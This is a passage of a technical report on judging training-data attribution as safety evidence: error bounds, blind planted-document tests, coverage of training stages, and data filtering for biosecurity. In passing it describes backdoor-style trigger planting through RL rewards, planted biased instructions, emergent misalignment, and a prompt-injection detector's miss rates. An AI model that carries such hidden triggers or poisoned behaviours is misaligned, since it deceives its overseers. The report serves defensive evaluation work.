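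False alarms matter most for claim (c), in which the developer attributes a high test score to leaked answers or ordinary textbooks. If the method wrongly gives those documents high attribution scores, the developer may dismiss a real capability. False alarms and misses both weaken claim (d), that removing named sources would remove the capability. A false alarm leads the developer to remove documents that had no effect, while a source that the method misses stays in the data and continues to contribute to the capability.

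A developer can always lower one error rate at the expense of the other by moving the threshold, so an evaluator should never accept one without the other. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, build this trade-off into the definition of influence. They ask how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with a group of documents from models trained without it. Suppose that removing the group shifts the query by μ standard deviations of the ordinary variation between training runs. For a test with false positive rate α,

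miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With α at 5% and μ at 1, the miss rate is Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74%. With μ at 3, it is 9%. These figures describe a perfect test that sees the result of one training run, so approximation would add further errors. MAGIC can detect smaller effects, but only for the run it replays.

Averages can also hide important effects. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one document always changes accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another changes it by 1% in one run out of ten. The two documents have the same average effect, but the second matters more if a developer trains several models and releases the strongest.

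Two methods may also disagree because they estimate different quantities. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a small image classifier for which they could compute influence almost exactly. The ranking of training examples still changed when they measured a different output of the model, or gave examples more weight instead of removing them. The evaluator therefore has to define a correct answer before counting errors. For a safety case, a sensible definition is the change in the model's score on the dangerous-capability test when the developer removes a group of documents and retrains with the usual recipe.

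### The planted-document test

Nobody has a complete list of the documents that gave a frontier model a skill, so the documents an attribution method misses in a real analysis can't be counted. An evaluator can measure misses with a planted-document test, which involves adding documents with a known effect to the training data and later counting how many of them the developer's method finds.

Someone outside the developer should write the documents to be planted in the training data. These should be harmless but have the same structure as hazardous text, such as a twelve-step recipe for an invented pottery glaze with made-up ingredients and temperatures. Because the recipe exists nowhere else, a model that correctly answers detailed questions about it must have learned it from the planted documents.

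Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test on this principle. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, continued the training of nine models on them, and asked questions that the articles answered. They also added three kinds of variant:

- paraphrases of the original article
- new documents that placed the same facts in a different context
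- decoys that kept the topic and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed for the answers

An evaluator can use the paraphrases and rewritten documents to measure misses, and the decoys to measure false alarms. A safety case also needs scattered plants, which imitate the forum posts in the controller example by spreading the recipe across forty documents, one step in each. The evaluator should count a scattered plant as found only if removing the flagged documents from a small retrained model's training data also removes the skill.

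The planted examples must look like the rest of the data, or the method may find them for the wrong reason. In the search corpus from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a simple rule based only on date format, length and the absence of web-crawling debris picked out 90.5% of the injected documents with no false alarms. Synthetic text can also make a detector look better than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. The detector missed 0.12% of the synthetic attacks but 13.8% of the original ones.

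The number of documents that teach each recipe, or its dose, matters as much as the wording. A recipe that appears in 10,000 documents is easy to find, so finding it is little evidence that the method would find a procedure that appears in five. The evaluator can train small models on different doses to find the smallest one that raises the test score by an amount that would matter to the safety case, such as five percentage points. Most planted recipes should be near that dose, but the doses should vary because a larger model may need more or less. After training, the evaluator should check which recipes the model learned. The rule for excluding recipes it did not learn must be fixed in advance, or the developer could argue for excluding the ones that its method missed.

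The developer's attribution team should not know which documents were planted, how many there are or what they are about. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, already runs blind tests like this. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how a separate quality division there prepares mock cases that look like ordinary police submissions. The division marks the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so that staff can identify them afterwards. At an AI company, a few data engineers could insert the planted documents and keep a sealed list of them. The attribution team would then receive queries about these documents mixed in with real queries.

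All this requires the developer's agreement before training starts. If the model already exists, the evaluator can only train a copy of it further on the planted material, as in *DataDignity*. That tests whether the method finds material the model saw last, which may be much easier than finding material from early in pretraining.

### How many plants an evaluator needs

A method that finds every plant may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all of n independent plants is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the upper 95% bound:

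upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound on the miss rate is 26% after no misses in 10 plants and about 5% after none in 59. Reaching 1% takes 299 plants with no misses. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), recommends the same kind of bound for forensic methods. If a study finds no errors in 100 tests, PCAST wants the jury to hear that the error rate could be as high as 3%, not that it is zero.

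If the method misses k plants, the bound is the miss rate m at which the chance of k or fewer misses is 5%. One miss in 59 plants raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%, and three misses raise it to 12.6%. The evaluator needs more plants for every miss to stay within a given bound.

| Plants missed | Plants needed for a 5% bound | Plants needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
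| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of plants beforehand. A developer who misses one of 59 and then asks for another 34 gets a second chance that the formula does not account for.

The formula also assumes that the plants are independent. Fifty-nine paraphrases of one recipe provide evidence closer to that of one plant than of 59 independent ones. The evaluator should also calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of plant. If a method finds all of 200 plainly worded plants but misses 5 of 20 indirect ones, the pooled miss rate is 2.3%, while the rate for indirect plants is 25%. Someone who wanted a good result could lower the pooled rate just by adding more easy plants.

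### What published tests suggest about the miss rate

Published experiments that resemble a planted-document test suggest that current methods miss many of the plants. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about a politician to a small fine-tuning dataset and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the result. They ranked the training examples by influence on the model's negative opinions. The top 20% of the ranking contained just over 60% of the biased instructions with their own method and 44% with an older one, LESS, compared with 20% expected from a random ranking. A reviewer who read the top fifth of the better ranking would still miss almost 40% of the plants. In a corpus of 400 million documents, reading a fifth would mean reading 80 million.

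Subtle planted examples were harder for LESS, the older method, to detect. One biased example paired a request for a short story about the politician's childhood with a response that included a few cynical asides. LESS gave this example a score of 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential, while the newer method placed it in the top 10%.

*DataDignity* tests how well different methods find the source of an answer when the question is disguised. Each method ranked the documents for a given answer and succeeded if any valid version of the source appeared in the top ten. The researchers compared eleven standard search methods with a scorer they trained for the task on other articles from the same collection.

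| Form of the question | Best standard search method | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrapped in a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or requiring several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even the trained scorer missed the source for 82.3% of the indirect questions. This is the most worrying result for a safety case, because someone using a model to cause harm would often need help with a problem that draws on several facts rather than a single fact from a document.

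These methods look for documents that support an answer. They do not estimate what would happen if the developer removed a document and retrained, so the table does not give miss rates for influence functions. The test was also easier than a real analysis because the collection had only a few thousand articles plus their variants, and because a method needed to find only one valid version of the source, while a developer who wants to remove a capability has to find nearly all the versions.

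### False alarms in a large corpus

Even a very low false positive rate produces an unmanageable number of false alarms in a pretraining corpus. If 1,000 of 400 million documents are relevant, a method that detects 90% of the relevant documents with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 900 relevant documents and 400,000 irrelevant ones.

- True flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- False flags: 399,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 400,000

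Only about one flag in 445 is correct. PCAST gives a formula that leads to the same answer. The share of flags that are correct is BF / (BF + POR), where BF is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (here 900) and POR is the number of irrelevant documents divided by the number of relevant ones (here 399,999). The result is 0.22%.

At two minutes per document, one person would need nearly seven years of full-time work to read all the flagged documents. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 444,000. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains, for a related kind of test, that N control items can certify a false positive rate no lower than 1/(N + 1). By the same limit, the developer would need about 444,000 harmless documents as controls to show that the rate had fallen that far.

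A developer with 400,000 flags can truthfully report "no material found" only if people or software reviewed the flags and dismissed them, or if the developer raised the threshold until the list was short. Dismissing flags also creates misses. Suppose a classifier clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. The list shrinks to about 4,000 false flags and 855 true ones, but the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%. The planted-document test should therefore cover the whole process, including the human review, and count a plant as found only if it is still flagged at the end.

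The false positive rate also depends on which harmless documents the evaluator uses, and random web pages are too easy to tell apart from harmful documents. When Jiao and colleagues added harmless look-alikes to their toxicity test, the score for LESS on an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.627 to 0.372, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A language model trained to classify unsafe text scored almost the same as before, dropping from 0.827 to 0.817. For biology, the harmless look-alikes would be ordinary virology papers, safety manuals and decoys from the planted-document test. The evaluator should also run a classifier on the same planted documents for comparison.

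### Lessons from forensic science

US judges have to decide whether expert testimony rests on reliable methods, and courts have argued for decades about how to establish error rates for fingerprints, bullets and similar evidence. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* recounts an exchange with an expert who put his error rate at zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". A developer would make the same mistake by calling an attribution method reliable because nobody had found a document it missed.

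PCAST concluded that only tests on samples with known answers can establish an error rate. It wanted the samples to resemble those in real cases, the examiners to have no information about the right answers, and people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the study. It also wanted researchers to fix the analysis in advance, release the data and have separate groups repeat the work. PCAST thought routine tests of individual examiners should ideally happen without their knowledge, but in 2016 it considered this unrealistic to require because nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures.

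The US Department of Justice rejects the view that only studies of this type can establish error rates for methods that rely on an examiner's judgement. PCAST itself accepts that researchers can validate each step of a fully objective method separately. An attribution developer could therefore argue that influence scores need no blind test because they come from a formula, but this argument doesn't cover the review, in which people decide which flagged documents are harmless.

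The difficulty of a test can affect the measured error rate more than the skill of the people taking it. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the comparisons in a widely used commercial test. In 2023, one version included three bullets from a different gun of a similar type, and examiners wrongly matched them to the suspect gun in 19.2% of comparisons. The president of the company that supplies the test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. AI developers would have the same interest in easy plants, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the difficulty.

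Undecided answers can also hide errors. Neuman and colleagues report that the Houston examiners made no false identifications in 51 blind cases but called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory accepts such answers when the evidence is poor, but Scurich and Albright argue that every answer should count towards the score. In attribution, the equivalent of an inconclusive answer is a document with no usable score. In one run of MAGIC, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. An evaluator should count a planted document with no score as a miss, because a null result would overlook it just as it would any other missed document.

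Safety evaluators cannot borrow a ready-made legal standard, because the law on machine-generated evidence remains unsettled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which discusses proposed federal Rule 707, suggests that validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for a machine's lack of explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, which is now more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

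### Proposed minimums

Attribution research does not appear to have an agreed error standard for safety evidence, so the minimums below are this report's own proposal. They apply separately to plainly worded, paraphrased, indirect and scattered plants.

| Use of the attribution result | Highest acceptable 95% bound | Items needed if the method makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Null result as supporting evidence | 20% miss rate for each kind of plant | 14 of each kind, 56 in total |
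| Null result as decisive evidence | 5% miss rate for each kind of plant | 59 of each kind, 236 in total |
| Harmless sources as the explanation for a high test score | 5% false positive rate on decoys | 59 decoys |

The 5% figure follows PCAST, which considers a forensic method unreliable if it wrongly declares a match 5% of the time or more, and thinks some uses call for a much lower rate. PCAST was worried about false matches because they can convict innocent people. For a null attribution result, the dangerous error is a miss, so the 5% ceiling should apply to misses. PCAST noted in a later addendum that the acceptable rate depends on context. An evaluator could reasonably demand 1% if a miss might contribute to mass deaths. The 20% figure is a looser judgement. With a higher miss rate, a developer who tried several methods could easily get a null result by luck.

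The table sets no limit on false alarms for null results, because a developer with enough reviewers can work through a long list. But the developer should disclose how many flags the method raised and how reviewers dismissed them. If the null result is decisive, outsiders should also recheck a random sample of the dismissed documents without knowing what the first reviewers decided.

None of the planting experiments above would meet even the 20% minimum. The trained scorer in *DataDignity* missed 22.8% of sources even though the questions were plain and the collection was tiny. A developer whose method does no better on data it planted itself should leave the null result out of the argument for inability.

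## How much of the training and behaviour the analysis covers

The planted-document test measures what a method misses among the documents the developer scored. It gives no information about training stages the developer never scored or behaviours for which the developer never ran a query. An evaluator therefore needs to know the analysis's coverage, meaning the share of the training stages, data and behaviours that it examined.

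The developer should report coverage separately for each training stage. Pretraining has so many more tokens than the later stages that a single overall percentage could be high even if the analysis left out reinforcement learning entirely.

| Line | What the developer should report | What attribution can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tokens scored, the total, and how the developer chose them | Score samples, or corpora of around 160 billion tokens with the less accurate methods |
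| Later high-quality data | Tokens scored, and the checkpoints used | Score all of it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every dataset used, and whether the developer scored it | Index millions of examples for a model with 70 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Which generated answers and rewards the developer kept | Trace reward-scored behaviour to training text; trace it to generated answers only unreliably |
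| Synthetic text and outputs of other models | Which model wrote the text, and from what sources | Score the text, but not the data behind the model that wrote it |
| Behaviours | Every query, and the step of the risk model it stands for | Trace any behaviour that has a smooth numerical measure |
| Groups | Which documents the developer scored together | Add up individual scores, which can fail badly for redundant documents |

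### Pretraining and later high-quality data

Researchers usually run attribution on only a sample of the pretraining data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) scores 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. With its method, ranking the whole corpus for a single query would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. Each query's gradient also takes up as much memory as the model, which limited the study to about 80 queries.

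A sample can miss rare documents. A random sample of 2.5 billion tokens from a corpus of 10 trillion covers one part in 4,000. If 1,000 documents in the corpus teach a dangerous procedure, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − 1/4,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 78%.

Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that their sample had missed the most influential documents, partly because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant to their questions about simple mathematics. This reasoning is weaker for hazardous procedures, which are much rarer in training data than arithmetic. A developer can make such omissions less likely by scoring both a random sample and every document that a classifier links to the hazard. It should report the results for the two sets separately, since the classifier will miss some relevant documents.

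Coverage also depends on which of the model's parameters the analysis includes. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed, but Vitel and Chhabra found useful signal in the middle attention layers.

Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller mixture of higher-quality text, a stage called mid-training or annealing. This mixture may be small enough to score in full. In a biosecurity experiment with MAGIC, Quirke and colleagues took a model whose developers had heavily filtered its training data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens. About 85% of the tokens came from a dataset of hazardous topics and the rest from annealing data. They then scored every token for its effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions.

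Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. Attribution clearly found tokens that mattered, but hazardous text made up most of the data, whereas it would be a tiny fraction of a real mid-training mixture.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and text from other models

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) heavily compressed each gradient to index 3.8 million example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters. Even with full coverage, the results were not reliable. A language model judged the top-ranked example completely irrelevant for 16.0% of 1,000 queries.

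Retraining a model of that size many times was infeasible, so they trained it for one more step on the retrieved examples and checked whether the query's answer became more probable. This shows that an example can affect the model now, but not that the model would lack the behaviour if it had never seen the example.

Ruis and colleagues left out fine-tuning data, reasoning that this stage mainly enhances abilities the model already has. *LoRIF* gives an example of what this exclusion can miss. In one fine-tuning conversation, a user presented a request for a discriminatory monologue as fiction, and the assistant added a disclaimer and complied. Attribution ranked this conversation first for many sensitive queries that did not resemble it, while a similarity search did not return it. The conversation probably affects the model's willingness more than its knowledge, so it matters less for an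 inability claim, which sets refusals aside. But developers can also fine-tune on technical instructions, which could matter more for such a claim.

Reinforcement learning often rewards behaviours that have no written correct answer. Quirke and colleagues describe a way to attribute these behaviours to training data. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, has a language model score each one, and uses the scores to compute a gradient that favours the better answers, which then serves as the attribution query. Jaburi and colleagues, whose work they cite, used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad harmful behaviour. Filtering out the data they found reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading harmful-content classifier.

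Attributing behaviour to rollouts, the answers a model generates during its own reinforcement learning, is harder. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this by rewarding a small model for writing "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In closely matched earlier runs, leaving out the rewarded rollouts cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out random ones made no difference. There was therefore a causal effect for attribution methods to detect.

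The methods mostly identified which training steps had changed the model, not which rollouts had taught the behaviour. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts, the conclusion for one saved model reversed after the model generated new answers.

The experiment used one algorithm and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Even so, an evaluator should ask for several runs and a comparison with gradient size. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses influence scores to filter faulty reasoning out of reinforcement learning, but filtering can tolerate mistakes that would undermine a null result.

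Attribution to rollouts also depends on the developer keeping them. Nautiyal's logs stored only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the text, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers for this analysis. Before training starts, an evaluator should settle what the developer will store.

A developer can score synthetic text in the same way as any other text, but attribution cannot trace that text to its own sources. Suppose an older model learned a procedure from a restricted manual and wrote a tutorial on it, and a newer model trained on that tutorial. Attribution on the newer model may flag the tutorial, but it cannot identify the manual as the source. The developer could truthfully report that the manual was never in the newer model's training data.

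The developer should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic dataset, with what prompts and from which source documents, and report how the older model scored on the dangerous-capability test. If the newer model learned from the older model's full probabilities for each next word, the attribution formula must also use that training objective, because the text alone omits part of what the newer model learned.

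### Choosing a query for something the model cannot do

Attribution traces measurable behaviour, but an inability claim is about a behaviour the model supposedly lacks. Ruis and colleagues, for example, chose reasoning tasks that their models got right at least 80% of the time. A developer whose model fails the dangerous task has no successful answers to trace, so it must trace something else instead.

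Influence functions require a query that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A pass-or-fail result is unsuitable because a tiny change in the parameters rarely turns a fail into a pass. The developer could instead use the probability that the model gives to an answer written by an expert.

Training data attribution can work even for a skill that a model has learned poorly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used a smooth measure of how strongly a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Removing the influential sentences from the training data hurt the models most on patterns they had learned poorly, including two on which they had scored only 55% and 31%. But those models had about 67 million parameters, and choosing between two sentences is much simpler than completing a dangerous procedure.

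A reward-scored query has a worse problem, because it can give every training document an influence score of zero, whatever the model learned from it. The method favours answers that score above their group's average. If the model makes eight attempts and the judge gives each a zero, no attempt is above average, so the gradient and all the influence scores are zero. A judge that gives partial credit avoids this, but the query then represents the steps the model can already do.

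The form of the query can also reverse the result. Nautiyal measured the similarity between the gradient for writing "QZXBT" and each of two queries for the same behaviour. One query used the word where it occurred in the model's own answers, and the other placed it artificially at the start of a reply. A similarity of 0 means no match, and a negative similarity means the gradients point in opposing directions.

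| Training run | Word in the model's own answers | Word placed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

A developer who used only the artificial query would have concluded there was no link, or even that training had discouraged the behaviour. The same could happen with an ideal answer written by an expert, which may read very differently from anything the model would write.

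An attribution query based on a test question can match the question's topic instead of the behaviour being tested. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a model's "evil" answers to their training data. For one test question, the standard method found data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, all of which the question mentioned. When they replaced the question with a direction inside the model that represented the trait, they found data about oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. A developer could use a similar direction for a hazardous skill, but someone would have to check that it represents the skill and not just the topic.

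Sindlinger and colleagues often ranked documents by the difference between their influence on the right answer and their influence on a wrong one. For two of their four grammatical patterns, ranking by influence on the right answer alone did not find the relevant sentences. Developers should therefore choose several kinds of query in advance for each step of the risk model, run them all, and report every result. An evaluator can test the same kinds of query on a planted recipe that the model has only partly learned.

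### Adding up the effects of a group

Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their individual scores. Quirke and colleagues state this additivity as an assumption behind the methods in their library. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that additivity follows from the linear approximation in the influence function. The actual effect of retraining without the group may differ from this sum.

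The controller manual and its forty forum posts show how large the error can be. Suppose each document closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's score on the procedure and a perfect score of 1. A model trained on n of these documents then scores 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

- With all 41 documents, the score is 0.9999.
- Removing any one document lowers the score by about 0.00003.
- Adding up the 41 individual effects predicts that removing all of them would lower the score by about 0.001.
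- Removing all of them actually lowers it by 0.9999.

The sum is about 900 times too small. For documents that are useful only together, it is too large. If one document gives the ingredients and another gives the temperatures, removing either may destroy the skill, so each gets full credit for it.

Heo and colleagues add a correction for every pair of examples in the group:

effect of removing S ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ κᵢⱼ

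Here Iᵢ is the ordinary score of example i, and κᵢⱼ measures how similarly examples i and j affect the query. Across six combinations of datasets and small models, the corrected estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sums did. The correction assumes that the removal changes the model only modestly. In the controller example, a correction of this kind would raise the predicted fall from about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, but the true fall is almost 100 percentage points.

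Sums can also hide opposing effects within a group, as with the worked examples that Lee and colleagues studied. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the estimate tends to be less accurate when the members' effects vary more.

Additivity holds reasonably well in some settings. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) tested it on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and the correlation with retraining fell only slightly when moving from single nodes to groups. However, the groups were random, and random groups contain few near-duplicates. For a safety case, the developer should test additivity on groups an evaluator chose because their members repeat or complete one another.

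### Influence spread across the training data

In image generators, the influence of a single training example shrinks as the dataset grows. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, call this attribution decay. They built 24 generators, each an ensemble of smaller models trained on different parts of the data. To find out what a generator would have produced without a particular image, they switched off every smaller model trained on that image, which removed the image's influence exactly, without retraining.

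The study repeated the removal for every unit of training data and recorded the largest change to each generated picture. A unit was usually one image, but for some generators it was all the images of one person or by one artist. The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images, and the largest change shrank as an inverse power of the number of images. This relationship fit well when change was measured as differences between pixels (R² = 0.85) and less well when it was measured as differences in meaning (R² = 0.59).

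Dai and Gifford also checked the result by retraining. They trained one model on 256 images and another on 1,024, then retrained each with one image left out at a time, for 1,282 models in all. Influence again fell as the dataset grew. It still fell as the dataset grew when they divided the data into 96 random units, so that each removal took out the same share of the data regardless of dataset size. Scoring larger random groups therefore does not by itself prevent the decline.

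MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) leaves open whether language models behave the same way. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy in the data causes the decay, which would make it likely in other kinds of model. Web text is certainly redundant. If Dai and Gifford are right, null results for single documents become more common as corpora grow, whether or not the model has the dangerous capability.

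Their experiments do not rule out attribution to well-chosen groups of training examples. Image generators occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, so attribution might still find a rare recipe that a language model had memorised. Language models can also depend heavily on a group of related examples. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model stopped solving the test problems.

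Influence spread across many documents is especially hard to deal with when the relevant documents don't look dangerous. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 30–55% of their factual questions among the 500 most influential documents. For reasoning questions, the figure was 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, even though many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the sample.

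The influential documents showed how to do the calculation instead. For every question about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics explaining how to find a slope. The same documents tended to influence answers to other questions of that type. By analogy, a model might work out a dangerous protocol from ordinary laboratory methods, and a reviewer looking for the protocol itself would not find it.

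Reasoning relied less on each document than factual recall did, but in the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for reasoning than for recall. Ruis and colleagues think this could be noise.

Indirect influence can be detectable when researchers remove enough of it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed 60,000 sentences at a time, about 2.5% of the corpus, which lowered the models' accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than random removals did. For 14 of the 15 patterns, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern.

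A model can also learn a fact after the sentences that state it have been removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact a model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained again. Accuracy on facts that the data had supported fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. Their filter probably missed some wordings, so a few direct statements may have remained.

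Models can learn a fact that no training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place labelled only "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again. Attribution would at best return a list of distances, which a reviewer would probably dismiss as harmless.

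This ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each place. Later work extends the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they are given later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations For Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that was trained on text about a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and that answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. A model can therefore learn a behaviour from a document that only describes it.

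### A sample coverage statement

The developer of a hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model reports a null attribution result for the production of a known biological agent. The model's training data divides as follows.

| Stage | Total tokens | Tokens scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 160 billion | 1.3% |
| Later high-quality data | 300 billion | 300 billion | 100% |
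| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 billion | 20 billion | 10% |
| All stages | 12.504 trillion | 484 billion | 3.9% |

This analysis would be ambitious, taking about eleven times as much compute as the published TrackStar run if compute grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. The pretraining data it covers would consist of 60 billion tokens drawn at random, or 0.5% of the corpus, and 100 billion that a classifier linked to biology or chemistry. If the classifier missed 100 relevant documents, there is a 61% chance that the random sample contains none of them.

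The developer wrote 120 queries, but 12 of the reward-scored ones gave no signal because every attempt got the same score. A coverage statement that an evaluator could use, and that would limit the weight of the null result accordingly, might read:

We scored 484 billion of the 12.504 trillion training tokens, including all the later high-quality data and supervised fine-tuning data. We did not score 11.84 trillion pretraining tokens, and we deleted the other 180 billion tokens, which were reinforcement-learning rollouts, before the analysis. Other models wrote about 2 trillion of the training tokens, and we have source documents for 40% of that text. We ran 108 usable queries, which cover four of the six steps in the risk model. We have no queries for hands-on troubleshooting or for planning across steps. None of the single documents or clusters of near-duplicates we scored passed the threshold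 we had set in advance. We did not test groups of documents that teach the procedure only in combination, and the analysis does not cover hazardous text that a user supplies or the model finds by search.

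## Checking attribution against the data filtering record

A null attribution result covers only the documents that a model trained on, while the filtering record covers those that the developer removed before training. An evaluator can use the two together to test claim (b), that the filter removed the material that mattered.

### What a good filtering record contains

Most published descriptions of filtering give too little detail to check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data and sexual content among the things the developer filtered, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its open-weight model, gpt-oss, reused the filters from GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out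 that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes filters hard to compare.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published a much fuller record in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without data filtering, to test whether filtering could stop a model from learning biology that might help with weapons. They defined that biology using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

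Their filter has two stages. A keyword search looks for 6,178 scientific terms that a language model extracted from papers on the target topics. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further review. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the search flags. The version that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute for training.

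| Item | What the developer should report | What O'Brien and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The hazard, and the examples that define it | WMDP-Bio, with 24,453 papers as examples |
| Rules | Search terms, classifiers and thresholds | Two or more of 6,178 terms, then a classifier in the milder version |
| Error | Miss rate and false alarms, and the documents used to measure them | The search missed about 2% of relevant test documents; 44–58% of the test documents it flagged were relevant |
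| Amount removed | A figure for each training stage | Strict version: 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents |
| Replacement data | What filled the gap | Flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and slightly more than one pass over the data |
| Later stages | Filtering of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic text | No such stages |
| Comparison model | The same training recipe without the filter | Yes |

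The 2% miss rate does not show how often the keyword search misses relevant web pages that use other words. Most of the test documents were scientific papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from those papers. O'Brien and colleagues drew the rest from web pages that the search had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. In the published figures, adding the 1,027 relevant web pages raised the detection rate from 98.02% to 98.21%, as expected if the search caught every one.

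Reading a random sample of what the filter let through would not settle the matter either. The strict version left about 375 million pretraining documents. If a reviewer read 3,000 of them and found nothing hazardous, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share would be 0.1%, or about 375,000 documents.

The amount removed is a poor measure of thoroughness too. Even the milder version of the filter removed documents such as an article on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Mistakes like these make the filter look more thorough than it is and the model slightly less useful.

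### What filtering does to a model

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also used a second format, in which the model rates how probable each answer is on its own, without seeing the four options together.

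In the second format, the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, which is about chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36%. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, however, the filtered models scored 34–37%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models were using general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A developer making an inability claim would have to show that such tricks explain the above-chance scores, because those scores would otherwise count against the claim.

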